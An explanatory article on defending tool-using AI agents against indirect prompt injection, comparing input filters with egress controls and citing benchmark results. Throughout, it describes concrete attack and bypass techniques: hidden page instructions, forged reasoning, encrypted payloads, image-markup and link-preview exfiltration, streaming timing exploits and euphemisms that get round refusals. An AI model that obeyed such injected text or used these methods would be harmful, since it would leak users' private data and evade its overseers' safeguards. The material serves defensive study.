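# Egress controls versus input filtering as defenses for tool-using language models

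## How outside text can make an agent leak data

Egress controls and input filters are two families of defense for tool-using language models. Such a model may fetch web pages, read a mailbox, run commands or send messages, and some of the text it reads comes from strangers. A stranger who plants instructions in that text may get the model to leak its user's private data. An input filter checks incoming content and blocks, removes or marks suspected instructions before the model uses them. An egress control, enforced outside the model, limits what may leave the system and where it may go ("egress" is the networking word for outbound traffic). Unlike a filter, which has to detect the attack, an egress control can prevent the leak even when the attack goes unnoticed.

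### The agent loop

A language model reads a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. An agent is a language model that works in a loop, calling tools and reading the results. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides the loop into six steps. The agent receives a system prompt from its developer and a request from its user. It may then look up documents in a database, and it may reason in writing about what to do next. It generates a tool call, which contains the name of a tool and the parameters to pass to it. Ordinary software runs the call. The result joins everything the model has already read, and the loop starts again.

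The model can reach the network only by writing a description of a call, which the software around it then carries out or refuses. An egress control can be applied at that step.

A conventional program can take commands through one interface and data through another. An agent keeps both in a single context window, the stretch of tokens the model reads before each prediction. That window holds the developer's prompt, the user's request, any private data the agent has looked up and the text of every page it has fetched. *Silent Egress* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) calls this context flattening. Text from an unknown website ends up alongside the user's own words, and the model has little basis for deciding which of them carries authority.

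Developers put special markers around each passage to record its role, such as system, user or tool. The roles are ranked, and the model is supposed to use tool output but never obey it. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested how much models rely on these markers. They wrapped identical web text in different role markers and trained simple classifiers (probes) to read the role from the model's internal activations. Because only the markers differed, the probes could learn only the markers' effect on the activations. The researchers then ran the probes on a conversation in gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI. Passages in the style of the model's own reasoning registered as reasoning almost regardless of their markers, with 85% probability under correct markers, 83% with no markers, and 85% when the whole conversation was marked as user text.

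Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the attack succeeded 2% of the time where the probes measured the least confusion and 70% of the time where they measured the most. This is only a correlation, but Ye and colleagues also have causal evidence. One of their attacks inserts forged reasoning that the model mistakes for its own. When they rewrote the forgeries to keep the argument but remove the model's characteristic style, the success rate fell from 61% to 10%.

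### Indirect prompt injection

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) recalls coining the term "prompt injection" for this mixing of trusted and untrusted text. The name dates from 2022 and alludes to SQL injection, an old attack in which someone types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. In most early examples, the user typed the attack directly. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023) showed that the attacker need not be the user, using Microsoft's Bing Chat, which then ran on GPT-4. Their term, "indirect prompt injection", means instructions that someone other than the user places in content the agent reads (a page, email, ticket or file). The attack scales well because one poisoned page can reach every agent that reads it.

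Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending a query and its data separately, so that the database never runs the data as a command. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which David C wrote for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, warns against expecting a similar fix for prompt injection. A language model predicts the next token without distinguishing instructions from data, and David C thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever eliminate the problem.

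Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise a web page. Earlier in the session, the agent logged in to a service on the user's behalf, so its context contains a session token, a string of characters that proves to the service that a request comes from a logged-in user. Anyone who obtains the token can act as that user until it expires. The page's author has hidden text in the page, invisible to human visitors, that instructs the agent to fetch another address that includes the token. If the model complies, the result is exfiltration, the transfer of private data to someone not entitled to it.

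### The confused deputy

Security engineers knew about this kind of failure long before language models. In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Norm Hardy tells a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler, the program that translates users' code, had permission to write in its own directory so that it could save usage statistics there. Users could name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

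Every piece of that system worked as its programmers had intended. Hardy attributed the problem to the compiler having authority from two sources and no way to keep them apart. A confused deputy is a program that someone less privileged can trick into misusing its legitimate authority. Tymshare's engineers patched the hole by adding a system call that let the compiler specify whose authority it was using for a given write. Hardy preferred a more fundamental fix, in which a file name alone would no longer open a file. The user would instead pass the compiler a capability, a single object that both identifies the file and grants access to it.

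An agent is a harder case than the compiler. It has no reliable way to declare whose authority it is using, because the user's request and the page's hidden passage reach it in the same form. David C therefore calls language models "inherently confusable" and advises developers to assume that an attacker who fools the agent effectively has direct access to its tools. The attacker also doesn't have to break any rule about what the agent may do. McHugh (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection*, separates attacks that overcome a model's refusal training from attacks that only steer how the agent uses permissions it already has. The summarising agent fetches pages routinely, so even a model trained to refuse harmful requests may not refuse another fetch.

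### Three conditions for theft

Willison gives the name "lethal trifecta" to three capabilities which together make this kind of theft possible:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any text or image an attacker might control
- the ability to communicate externally in a way that could carry the data out

The summarising agent has all three, and the theft fails if any one is missing. Without the token in its context, the model may follow the hidden passage but has nothing worth sending. If the agent reads only pages that no attacker can write to, the passage never reaches it. If the agent cannot send anything to an address the attacker chooses, the token does not leak, even when the model follows the passage.

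The argument is sound because it follows from what theft requires, but it holds only when a condition is completely absent, and external communication is easy to underestimate. To read a web page, a computer must send a request to a server, whose owner sees the exact address requested. That address can contain arbitrary text, so the agent's fetch tool, which looks read-only, provides both the untrusted content and a way to send data out. Willison adds that loading an image, or offering a link for the user to click, can also send data out.

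OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) applies source-and-sink analysis from security engineering to ChatGPT. A source is a way for an attacker to influence the agent, and a sink is an action that does harm when misused. An attack needs both. Here, the web page is a source and the fetch call is a sink. Willison's conditions cover only sinks that leak data, but a sink could also be a payment or a command that deletes files.

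Each of the three conditions is also something people want from an agent. An assistant is much less useful if it cannot see its user's mail, and it cannot do research without reading outside text. Willison has argued repeatedly that the ability to send data out is generally the easiest of the three to remove without ruining the product. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, a ChatGPT setting that reached ordinary accounts in June 2026, follows that reasoning by limiting outbound requests. OpenAI acknowledges that injected text can still get in and distort an answer.

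### From page to theft in five steps

Lan and colleagues describe the attack as a chain of five transitions. In their case, which is close to that of the summarising agent, the user's message is a fixed request to summarise a page, and the secret is in the context. Applied to the session token, the chain is as follows.

| Step | What happens | Which defense acts |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Content arrives | The fetch tool downloads the page, hidden passage included | Input filter, before the acting model reads the text |
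| 2. Content enters the context | The passage joins the user's request and the token in one stream | Model hardening, through labels that mark the page as data |
| 3. Behaviour changes | The model treats the passage as part of its task | Model hardening, through training to ignore such passages |
| 4. Tool call | The model writes a new fetch call with the token in the address | Egress control, before software runs the call |
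| 5. Data leaves | The request travels to the attacker's server, which records the address | Egress control at the network boundary |

The agent then finishes its summary, which may be good. The user has no reason to suspect anything, and a safety filter that checks only the final answer would find nothing wrong. In the variant that Lan and colleagues study, the software automatically fetches a preview of any link, so the hidden passage can be in a page title or description that the user never sees.

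Model hardening, in the middle rows, means prompting or training the acting model to ignore injected instructions. An input filter is a separate check and can be a separate model. Hardening helps. Ye and colleagues gave an agent a command line and a local file of secrets, asked it to summarise a web page, and ran 100 attacks. Plain injected commands to steal the secrets succeeded 0–2% of the time on most of the OpenAI models they tested, all from 2025, and 26% of the time on gpt-oss-20b. When they added forged reasoning to the same commands, success rose to 56–70% on every model.

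An egress control can be a learned classifier instead of a fixed rule. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 describes a product mode that filters incoming tool results and uses a classifier to block dangerous outgoing tool calls. The classifier sits outside the acting model and can stop a leak, so it is an egress control, but because it is learned, it can be wrong in ways that a list of permitted destinations can't. David C would rather developers rely on deterministic safeguards, which involve no language model.

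### How researchers keep score

Attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the attacker reaches their goal under a stated setup. The rate depends heavily on that setup, including how many attempts the attacker gets. Anthropic reports that, on a benchmark of 28 scenarios built with the security firm Gray Swan, the same attacks against Claude Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time when the attacker had one attempt and 2.0% of the time when the attacker had 15.

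A persistent attacker can succeed even when each attempt is unlikely to work. In one coding test, Anthropic allowed an automated attacker 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios. With extended reasoning and no extra safeguards, Opus 5 failed to resist 0.56% of attempts, yet at least one attempt succeeded in 13 of the 40 scenarios. If each attempt had the same independent chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts would be 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, or about 67% here, which is 27 scenarios. The true count was about half that, so the successes must have been concentrated in a minority of weak scenarios. Whether a deployment resembles one of those scenarios therefore matters more to its operator than the average success rate.

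A false positive is a legitimate item that a defense blocks. A filter might block a security researcher's article that quotes an injection to explain it, and an egress control might block a request to a harmless site that nobody thought to permit. Even a low false positive rate can be a problem when attacks are rare. If one page in 10,000 carries an attack and a filter wrongly flags one clean page in 100, it will raise about a hundred false alarms for every real attack, and people tend to switch off a filter that is wrong that often.

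An adaptive attacker knows the defense and keeps changing the attack until it works. Testing against a fixed set of old attacks can make a defense look much stronger than it is, because its builders may have trained it on similar attacks. Adaptive tests are better, but some are more adaptive than others. The attacker in Anthropic's coding test refined its methods on earlier models and then used them on Opus 5, so it was not adapting to Opus 5 itself. But it practised on the same scenarios that Anthropic used for scoring, and it could fail thousands of times without anyone noticing, which few real attackers can do.

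### Recognising an attack or bounding its effect

OpenAI argues that the most effective prompt injections now resemble social engineering, which deceives through plausible requests, more than crude commands to ignore previous instructions. To catch them, a filter has to detect something like a lie, often without the context that would expose it. OpenAI concludes that designers should limit the damage a deceived agent can do, much as a company caps the refunds a customer-service worker can issue.

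That is a good argument against relying on filters alone, but egress controls have limits too. A filter that catches the hidden passage prevents every harm the passage might have caused, including a false summary or a deleted file, whereas an egress control prevents only the leak. Leaks are also hard to recognize when the agent's job involves sending things. Suppose the user asks for the summary by email, and the page lists an address for its "editorial team". The control must either block a message the user may want or have some way to tell a colleague's address from an attacker's.

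## What an input filter has to recognise

An input filter has to separate content the agent should use from content written to hijack it, before the agent acts on either. Published success rates for filters range from very low to nearly perfect, often for the same filter, depending on how hard the attacker tried.

### Kinds of filter

Many filters are trained classifiers. The developer collects examples of ordinary text and known injections, then fine-tunes a small language model to score how likely a new passage is to be an attack. Software around the agent blocks or removes any passage that scores above a threshold. These classifiers need little enough compute to run on every page and email. However, they learn to recognise text that resembles past attacks, and most of them score each passage without access to the user's request.

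A developer can instead have a second language model act as judge. The judge is given the passage, and possibly the user's request, and asked a question such as whether the passage contains instructions meant for an AI assistant. A capable judge may recognise an attack unlike any in a training set. It also costs more per page, and because it is a language model reading the attacker's text, the attacker can try prompt injection on the judge too.

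The simplest filters delete text that a human reader could not see, such as white text on a white background, comments in a page's source code and invisible characters, without analysing its meaning. This easily removes a common hiding place for instructions, but it does not remove instructions in visible text. Users who ask for a summary to avoid reading the page may well miss those too.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes a filter, called "prompt injection probes", that runs in many of the company's products. It inspects tool results before the model acts on them and flags anything that looks like an injected instruction.

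### Hardening the model instead

Model hardening, unlike a filter, leaves the hostile text in place. Spotlighting marks passages so that the model can tell the user's words from outside text, and adds a prompt that explains the marks. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outside text. Both require changing only the prompt. In Ye and colleagues' experiments, role markers made little difference to which role gpt-oss-20b perceived, so marks alone seem a weak defense.

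StruQ and SecAlign change the model itself. StruQ uses reserved markers to separate the user's instruction from outside data, and strips counterfeit markers out of the data. It then fine-tunes the model on examples in which the data contains a command and the correct answer ignores it. SecAlign pairs two answers to each such example and trains the model to prefer the one that obeys the user over the one that obeys the injected command.

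A hardened model has access to the user's request, which most filters don't. But a filter works with any acting model, including one its developer cannot retrain, and it can raise an alarm when it detects something suspicious.

### Twelve defenses against adaptive attackers

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough test of both approaches. The researchers, who include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defenses, most of which had near-zero attack success rates in their original papers. Two of them, RPO and Circuit Breakers, protect against jailbreaks, in which the user tries to get forbidden content out of the model. The other ten protect against prompt injection.

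All the attacks repeat the same loop of proposing a text, scoring how well it works, keeping the best candidates and revising them. Nasr and colleagues ran this loop in four ways.

- The gradient attack uses the model's internals to calculate which changes of token would make the wanted output more likely. They used it only on RPO, where it succeeded 96% of the time.
- The reinforcement-learning attack trains an attacking model. In each session the attacker gets five tries, sees the defended system's response and a score after each, and learns from what scored well.
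- The search attack has Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrite earlier candidates while another model grades them from 1 to 10. It can query the defended system up to 800 times per scenario.
- The human attack was an online competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

The attackers succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defenses. The reinforcement-learning attack succeeded against StruQ in every case and against Circuit Breakers on every test prompt. The search attack succeeded 96% of the time against MetaSecAlign, a fine-tuned Llama model in the SecAlign line. Its developers had reported an attack success rate of 2%.

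Most of the injection tests used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent does simulated office and travel tasks while some of what it reads contains an injection. The table gives results for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The stock attack is a fixed template that comes with the benchmark. The last column includes only scenarios in which the search succeeded.

| Defense | Ordinary tasks completed | Stock attack succeeds | Search attack succeeds | Median queries to first success |
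|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% | 14 |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 73% | 21% | 95% | 14 |
| PromptGuard (classifier) | 72% | 26% | 94% | 21 |
| Model Armor (classifier) | 59% | 28% | 90% | 22 |
| Protect AI (classifier) | 39% | 15% | 90% | 30 |
| PIGuard (classifier) | 39% | 0% | 71% | 46 |
| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% | 20 |

With Spotlighting in place, the stock attack succeeded about 1% of the time and the search attack more than 95% of the time. The 1% figure comes from tests on MetaSecAlign, which already resisted the stock attack 95% of the time without Spotlighting. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, Spotlighting barely affected even the stock attack.

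Some of the gap between the two attack columns comes from the number of tries. The stock attack gets one text per scenario, while the search succeeds if any of up to 800 queries works. But the search rarely needed close to that many, and half of its successes against Spotlighting on Gemini took 14 queries or fewer.

Among the classifiers, PIGuard resisted attacks best and PromptGuard had almost no effect. The two most resistant, PIGuard and Protect AI, also disrupted the agent's work the most. With either in place, Gemini completed 39% of its ordinary tasks instead of 74%. Protect AI's classifier also wrongly flagged and redacted some of the secrets that attackers were trying to obtain. Raising the detection threshold would let through more legitimate text, but also more attacks.

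Many of the texts that got past the classifiers read like dull workplace notes. One cited a company policy that anyone who reschedules a meeting must delete a certain temporary file. A classifier strict enough to flag that text would also flag a lot of real notes.

MELON and Data Sentinel try to avoid this problem by testing how a text affects a model's behaviour. Data Sentinel gives a detector model a secret word to repeat, tells it to ignore the text that follows, and then adds the incoming text. If the detector fails to repeat the word, the text has redirected it. MELON runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a request to summarise. If the agent makes the same tool call in both runs, the incoming text must have prompted it, because the second run did not include the user's request.

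Attackers got around both MELON and Data Sentinel. Against MELON on Llama 3.3 70B, the search attack used injections that took effect only when the agent was not summarising. It succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker did not know how the defense worked and 95% when the attacker had full knowledge. The attack on Data Sentinel redefined the terms of the task instead of openly changing it, and the victim model then did the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about as well as with no defense.

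At least one participant succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both people and the automated search attempted, while the search succeeded in 69% and the best individual in 75%. The competition paired each defended task with an undefended copy. In the Spotlighting pair, the share of participants' submissions that succeeded rose from 28.8% to 43.7% on Gemini 2.5 Flash when the defense was on, and fell from 10.9% to 2.7% on Grok 4. Each pair covers just one task, so these results are weak evidence about Spotlighting in general, but they don't suggest a dependable benefit.

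These attackers could watch the defended system respond, and against the classifiers the search also received the detector's confidence score. An outsider usually lacks these advantages. Nasr and colleagues tested whether each defense could hold at all, and deliberately did not consider how much effort it would take to break. GPT-5 Mini resisted the attacks noticeably better than the other models. The search succeeded against it 75% of the time with no defense, 49% with PIGuard and 47% with Spotlighting. The researchers expect that a larger search budget would raise these rates.

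### Where current models stand

Models have improved a lot since then. VentureBeat reported that in February 2026 an attacker with 200 tries broke Claude Opus 4.6 in 78.6% of computer-use tests, where the model operates a screen directly, without Anthropic's safeguards and in 57.1% with them. By July, Anthropic's attacker, also with 200 tries, broke Claude Opus 5 in only one of 14 computer-use scenarios.

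Filters have improved separately from the models they protect. In Anthropic's browser tests of Claude Opus 4.5, an adaptive attacker succeeded 8.0% of the time against the model alone, 7.6% with the company's old safeguards and 1.4% with improved ones. In the July coding test of Opus 5, turning on the probes cut the share of attempts that succeeded from 0.56% to 0.18%, and the number of scenarios in which an attack succeeded from 13 to 4 out of 40.

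Two months later, the security firm Gray Swan had a stronger attacker, trained for longer and on more varied attacks. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1, from September 2026, gives results for both attackers on the same 40 coding scenarios, with 200 attempts at each. All the models tested used extended thinking.

| Model | Older attacker, no probes | Older attacker, probes | Stronger attacker, no probes | Stronger attacker, probes | Scenarios broken by stronger attacker despite probes |
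|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 2.05% | 56.87% | 12.80% | 36 of 40 |
| Opus 5 | 2.68% | 0.39% | 90.93% | 18.21% | 40 of 40 |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 0.09% | 19.47% | 15.76% | 35 of 40 |

The probes stopped about four in five of the attempts that would otherwise have worked against Opus 5, but the attacker still broke every scenario at least once. The probes stopped only about one in five of those against Sonnet 5, perhaps because most of the attacks good enough to work on that model were also hard for the probes to distinguish from harmless input.

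These rates need careful interpretation because Anthropic ran the September tests, unlike July's, with its cybersecurity classifiers on. The classifiers route some requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which probably explains why the older attacker did better against Opus 5 than it had in July. Every success recorded for the stronger attacker against Fable 5.1 was in fact against the older model, and none of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. But the routing isn't random, so the requests Fable 5.1 answered may have been the easier ones. Opus 5 was itself vulnerable to the stronger attacker. Anthropic describes the setup as highly permissive but plans to use it as its main coding test.

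Comparisons between companies rely mostly on fixed collections of attacks. In the September edition of Gray Swan's benchmark, which has 37 scenarios, an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 1.0% of the time against Fable 5.1 and 9.2% against Gemini 3.7 Flash, the most robust model from another company. Most of the rest were between 24% and 53%. Gray Swan tested the Claude models without injection filters, while the other companies' public services may have included some. The attack success rate for Opus 5 rose from 2.0% in July to 4.8%, after Gray Swan added nine scenarios and 670 attacks and Anthropic started counting the fallback model. Claude Opus 5.5, released later in September, did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test in its *System Card* (Anthropic, 2026).

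Other laboratories have published less. In mid-2026, VentureBeat found one injection evaluation from OpenAI, which used known attacks, and none from Google. OpenAI acknowledged in *GPT-Red* (2026) that its latest models had saturated the commonly used robustness tests, and it trained an automated attacker to find harder ones. In October, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Sol scored 97.13% on defense against indirect injection and 99.99% against direct injection, according to *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026). PromptArmor, the security vendor behind *FrontierBreach*, says that its attacks still work on frontier models from every provider, including Google's Gemini 4 Carbon.

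### Detecting a lie without context

OpenAI's comparison of filtering to lie detection, from March 2026, rests on an argument in four steps.

1. The most effective attacks on real systems now resemble social engineering.
2. Every sentence in such an attack could appear in a legitimate message. It is an attack because its claims are false: the sender has no such role, or the "compliance" site belongs to a thief.
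3. Checking those claims takes knowledge from outside the message, and a filter that sits between the agent and the outside world often lacks it.
4. The filter's problem is therefore as hard as detecting a lie or misinformation, and it will usually miss a fully developed attack.

OpenAI's example is an email attack that outside researchers reported in 2025. The email opens like a routine follow-up about a company restructuring, lists a few chores, and asks for an employee's name and address to be sent to an outside destination for "enrichment and verification". In testing, the attack succeeded half the time when the user asked ChatGPT to research the day's messages and check every source that might be relevant to a new-employee process.

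The email does refer to the reader's "assistant tool" and claim that the tool has full authorisation. Colleagues rarely write this to one another, so a judge model could treat it as a warning sign. But attackers can leave such clues out. The note about deleting a temporary file had none, and it got past Protect AI's classifier. So the second step holds for the best attacks, though not for OpenAI's own example.

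The third step depends on how the developer builds the filter. A developer can show a judge model the user's request, the company directory and the sender's history. If the user had asked only for the time of a meeting, a demand to submit an employee's address would stand out. But the user in OpenAI's test made such a broad request that the email looked relevant. In that case, it would be most useful to know who controls the destination for the data, which an egress control can check without deciding whether the email is honest.

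OpenAI gives no detection rate to support its statement that filters don't usually catch these attacks. It also says that most attempts to steal data from ChatGPT fail because safety training leads the model to refuse. If the acting model can recognise most of these lies, a filter with the same context should recognise them fairly often too. The argument therefore shows that nobody should expect a filter to be reliable, but not that filters are useless.

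Some attacks contain no lie for the filter to detect. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes a test of auto mode in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which Anthropic commissioned. Auto mode pairs the probes with a classifier on outgoing actions. The testers ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and no attack succeeded. The security researcher Johann Rehberger then built a website that led the agent through a series of sensible-looking steps until it ran the attacker's code. The site never told the model to do anything harmful. The attack worked more often than not, though on a small sample.

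### Instructions that arrive encrypted

Social engineering leaves the attacker's instructions in text that a filter can read, but an attacker can also hide them with encryption. Adversa AI's *Grok chat history leak* (August 2026) describes such an attack on Grok, xAI's assistant. The user asks Grok to summarise a web page that contains encrypted text, the material needed to derive the key, and directions for decrypting it. Grok runs the decryption in its sandbox, an isolated environment where it can execute code. The attacker's instructions then appear as the output of Grok's own program, and Grok follows them and sends the user's chat history to the attacker, without the user clicking anything or getting a warning.

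Attackers have disguised instructions with letter substitutions or simple encodings such as base64. Language models can decode these just by reading them, and a filter built on a language model may be able to as well. But recovering strongly encrypted text requires running the decryption algorithm, so a filter that classifies text without executing anything has only random-looking characters to classify, even with the key on the same page.

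Adversa AI, a security firm reporting its own discovery, says that it told xAI about the attack in June and could still reproduce it on 19 August. The firm also used encryption to get Google's Gemini to produce content that the model normally refuses, though the success rate had fallen sharply since June. In the Gemini case, the instructions came directly from the user.

A filter could flag pages that combine encrypted text with a key and a request to decrypt. Few pages do this, but programming tutorials are among them, and a coding agent reads many of those. It is better to run the filter again on the sandbox's output, where the instructions are in plain language. That works only if the developer treats the output of the model's own code as untrusted, a step that Grok's defenses apparently lacked. The filter would still have to recognise an ordinary injection, which is difficult in itself.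 Adversa AI recommends controls at later stages, including a check on any tool call whose arguments derive from fetched or decrypted content.

### What the error rates mean in use

Suppose one document in 100,000 is malicious, and a filter catches 95% of malicious documents and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones. Out of a million documents, it will flag on average 9.5 of the 10 malicious ones and about 10,000 clean ones. For even half of its flags to be correct, the false positive rate would have to fall to about one in 105,000.

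Software can delete flagged documents without human approval, but the agent loses them. An agent that reads 100 clean documents for one task would lose at least one 63% of the time. Such losses probably account for much of the work that agents failed to finish in Nasr and colleagues' tests.

Repeated attempts also make a filter more likely to fail. If it misses 5% of attacks, an attacker with 20 independent tries will get at least one past it 64% of the time. With a 1% miss rate, the chance is 18% after 20 tries and 63% after 100. If GPT-6 Sol's 97.13% means that 2.87% of attacks succeed, at least one of 20 independent tries would succeed 44% of the time. An attack that gets past a filter can still fail, because the acting model may ignore the attacker's instructions.

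Real attempts aren't independent, as Anthropic's coding test of Opus 5 showed. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If attempts were independent, the rate would be similar for ten attempts, at 38%, but over 99% for 100. Sending one email to a thousand inboxes is an extreme case of dependence, since a filter that treats identical text identically will stop every copy or none. An adaptive attacker can also do better than independence predicts by learning from each failure.

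### Whether 99% is a failing grade

Willison has argued that in application security, 99% is a failing grade. The remaining 1% matters more than it would if attacks were accidental, because attackers search for wording that gets through, and others can copy it once it is found. In July 2026, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported that attacks on Opus 5 had failed in all 129 browser scenarios with Anthropic's full safeguards on, but it also cited OpenAI's admission the previous December that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

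Nasr and colleagues' figures suggest that a filter makes attacks harder, but only slightly. Without a defense, the search needed a median of 13 queries to find a working attack on Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared with 21 to 46 when a classifier was present. The true increase is somewhat larger, because those medians leave out the scenarios that the search never solved. A few dozen queries are little trouble for an attacker who can practise on a copy of the system, but they are a bigger obstacle for someone who has to send each attempt to a live target.

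That attacker also risks alerting the defender. If a filter catches 95% of independent tries, it will flag 19 on average before the first one gets through, and the chance that it flags none is only 5%. Those flags are of little use among 10,000 false alarms unless the defender can group them, for instance by noticing 19 slightly different emails from one sender. An attacker who rehearses elsewhere produces no flags until the real attempt.

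The most convincing argument for input filters is that they also guard against harms other than leaks. Some injections in Nasr and colleagues' tests told the agent to delete a file or to invite a stranger into a company's chat workspace. A list of permitted destinations might well allow even the invitation, since the request would go to a chat service the company already uses. Nasr and colleagues got past every detector they tested, but they still consider detectors a useful, though limited, part of a broader defense.

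## The routes by which data leaves

An attacker whose injection gets past both the filter and the model's training still needs a way to get the data out. An exfiltration channel is any action whose content the model can influence and the attacker can observe. An hourly request by the agent's software for the same weather page is not a channel, because the model can't influence it. A note saved to a private folder isn't one either, because the attacker can't see it unless another program sends it on. The model can leak a secret without writing it out, because the page's owner can learn something from which page the model chooses to open. In one demonstration, a researcher used such choices to leak a name letter by letter.

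McHugh calls this part of an attack the return channel and points out that some attacks, such as those that only destroy data, don't need one.

The table lists the main channels. The third column covers only what the user has to do after the model has followed the injection.

| Channel | Who makes the request | User action needed | Where a control can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link in an answer | User's browser | A click | Chat window, before it shows the link |
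| Address opened by a tool | Agent's software or the provider's server | None | Before the tool runs, or at the network boundary |
| Image in an answer | User's browser | None | Chat window, before it loads the image |
| Link preview | Messaging service | None | Message settings, or the messaging service |
| Post, email or pull request | Agent's tool | None, unless the software asks for approval | Before the tool runs |
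| Message or file that loads something later | Mail program or a background service | Opening the message, or none | When the agent writes it, or when a program opens it |
| Text typed into a page | Agent's browser | None | Before the browser types |
| Domain-name lookup | Any device or program that looks up the name | None | The name server that handles the lookup |

The second column matters because a control can only stop requests that pass through it. A company's firewall, for example, cannot stop a request that a messaging service makes from its own servers.

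### Links and fetched addresses

In the simplest leak, the model writes a link with private data in the address and the user clicks it. McHugh cites an attack on Slack's AI assistant that worked this way. A careful user might notice the odd address, though a link's visible text can hide it.

If the agent can open pages itself, the attacker doesn't need the user to click. Willison, in *45 posts tagged “exfiltration-attacks”*, describes an October 2025 test by the browser company Brave on Fellou, a browser with a built-in agent. Brave's researchers only told Fellou to go to a page. Following text on that page, the agent opened the user's Gmail, read the title of a recent email, and then opened another address that included the title. Willison could not tell from Brave's post whether Fellou's developers had fixed the problem.

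A similar attack can start with a support request. Many companies automatically turn customers' emails into tickets in Jira, a system for tracking software work. Zenity Labs, the research team of a security firm, sent a poisoned email that became a ticket. When a developer asked Cursor, a coding agent, to look at the ticket, it would sometimes search the code for a login token and open a web address containing it. Models often refuse to steal credentials, so the ticket called the token an "apple" and described what it looked like. The company behind Cursor replied that this was a known issue and advised users to connect only to tools that read trusted content. Willison thinks that advice is hard to follow, because attackers have many ways to get text in front of a model.

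An egress control on fetched addresses has to check every request. trackr.live's *The Model Writes the URL That Leaks Your Data* recounts an attack called Reprompt on the consumer version of Microsoft's Copilot, whose leak check covered only the assistant's first outbound request. Researchers at the security firm Varonis had Copilot do everything twice, and the second request went through. Their server then replied with further instructions and drew out the user's data a piece at a time.

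### Images that load by themselves

Many chat windows display an image when the model's answer contains image markup. The user's browser requests the image from the server at whatever address the model wrote, and the server's owner receives any private data in that address. The server can reply with a single transparent pixel, so the user sees nothing strange.

Rehberger reported this technique to OpenAI and Microsoft in 2023. Zenity dates the demonstration on Bing Chat to June of that year and wrote more than two years later that the technique was still relevant. Microsoft responded by limiting which sites could supply images to Bing Chat. OpenAI did not mitigate the problem in ChatGPT until December 2023, when the web version began checking image addresses before loading them.

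Later cases are further complicated because chat products show an answer while the model is still writing it. In May 2025, the firm Legit Security described an attack on Duo, GitLab's coding assistant. Hidden text in a project contained instructions for Duo to put private source code into an image address. Duo displayed its answers piece by piece, so the browser could request the image before the answer was complete. GitLab's fix stopped Duo from displaying image and form tags that pointed outside GitLab's domain.

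Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) describes the same timing problem in Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise Search, an assistant that searches a company's emails, meetings and files. The victim clicked a link to a genuine Microsoft address, and Copilot treated the search text in that link as instructions from the user. An input filter that screens only retrieved documents would not have checked that text. Copilot then found an email and put its subject line in an image address. Subject lines often include security codes for logging in.

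Microsoft had planned for dangerous markup in answers. Its software wrapped each finished answer in a block that browsers show as plain text. The order of events defeated it:

1. Copilot began to stream an answer containing an image tag.
2. The browser read the tag and sent a request for the image.
3. Copilot finished the answer, and the software wrapped it as text.

The email title had already left by the third step. A Bing service on the page's list of permitted image hosts forwarded it to the attacker.

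Microsoft fixed SearchLeak and rated it critical. The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026) reported scores below critical on the standard ten-point severity scale, 6.5 from Microsoft and 7.5 from the US National Vulnerability Database.

A developer could close the timing gap by holding back the whole answer until a check finishes, but users would wait longer to see any text. Varonis instead recommends cleaning the markup when it is displayed. Loading no remote images is safer still. When Rehberger's blog reported that Google AI Studio loaded images from any source, Google's immediate fix was to show image tags as text. Google has been less strict elsewhere. In November 2025, a researcher reported an image leak in Antigravity, Google's coding tool, and said Google had called it intended behavior.

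### Link previews

When someone posts a link in Slack, Discord or Telegram, the service often fetches the page to show its title and a thumbnail. In Lan and colleagues' experiments, the hidden instructions came in through a preview. Willison (2024) explained in *The dangers of AI agents unfurling hyperlinks* that a preview can also carry data out. A hijacked chatbot posts a link with private data in the address, and the service fetches the page before anyone clicks.

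Willison relayed Rehberger's advice that software posting to Slack can use two settings to turn off previews for its own messages. PromptArmor's *Data Exfil from Agents in Messaging Apps* later reported that OpenClaw, a popular personal agent that people talk to through messaging apps, had the same problem by default on Telegram. PromptArmor says users can stop the leak by adding one line to OpenClaw's configuration that turns off previews.

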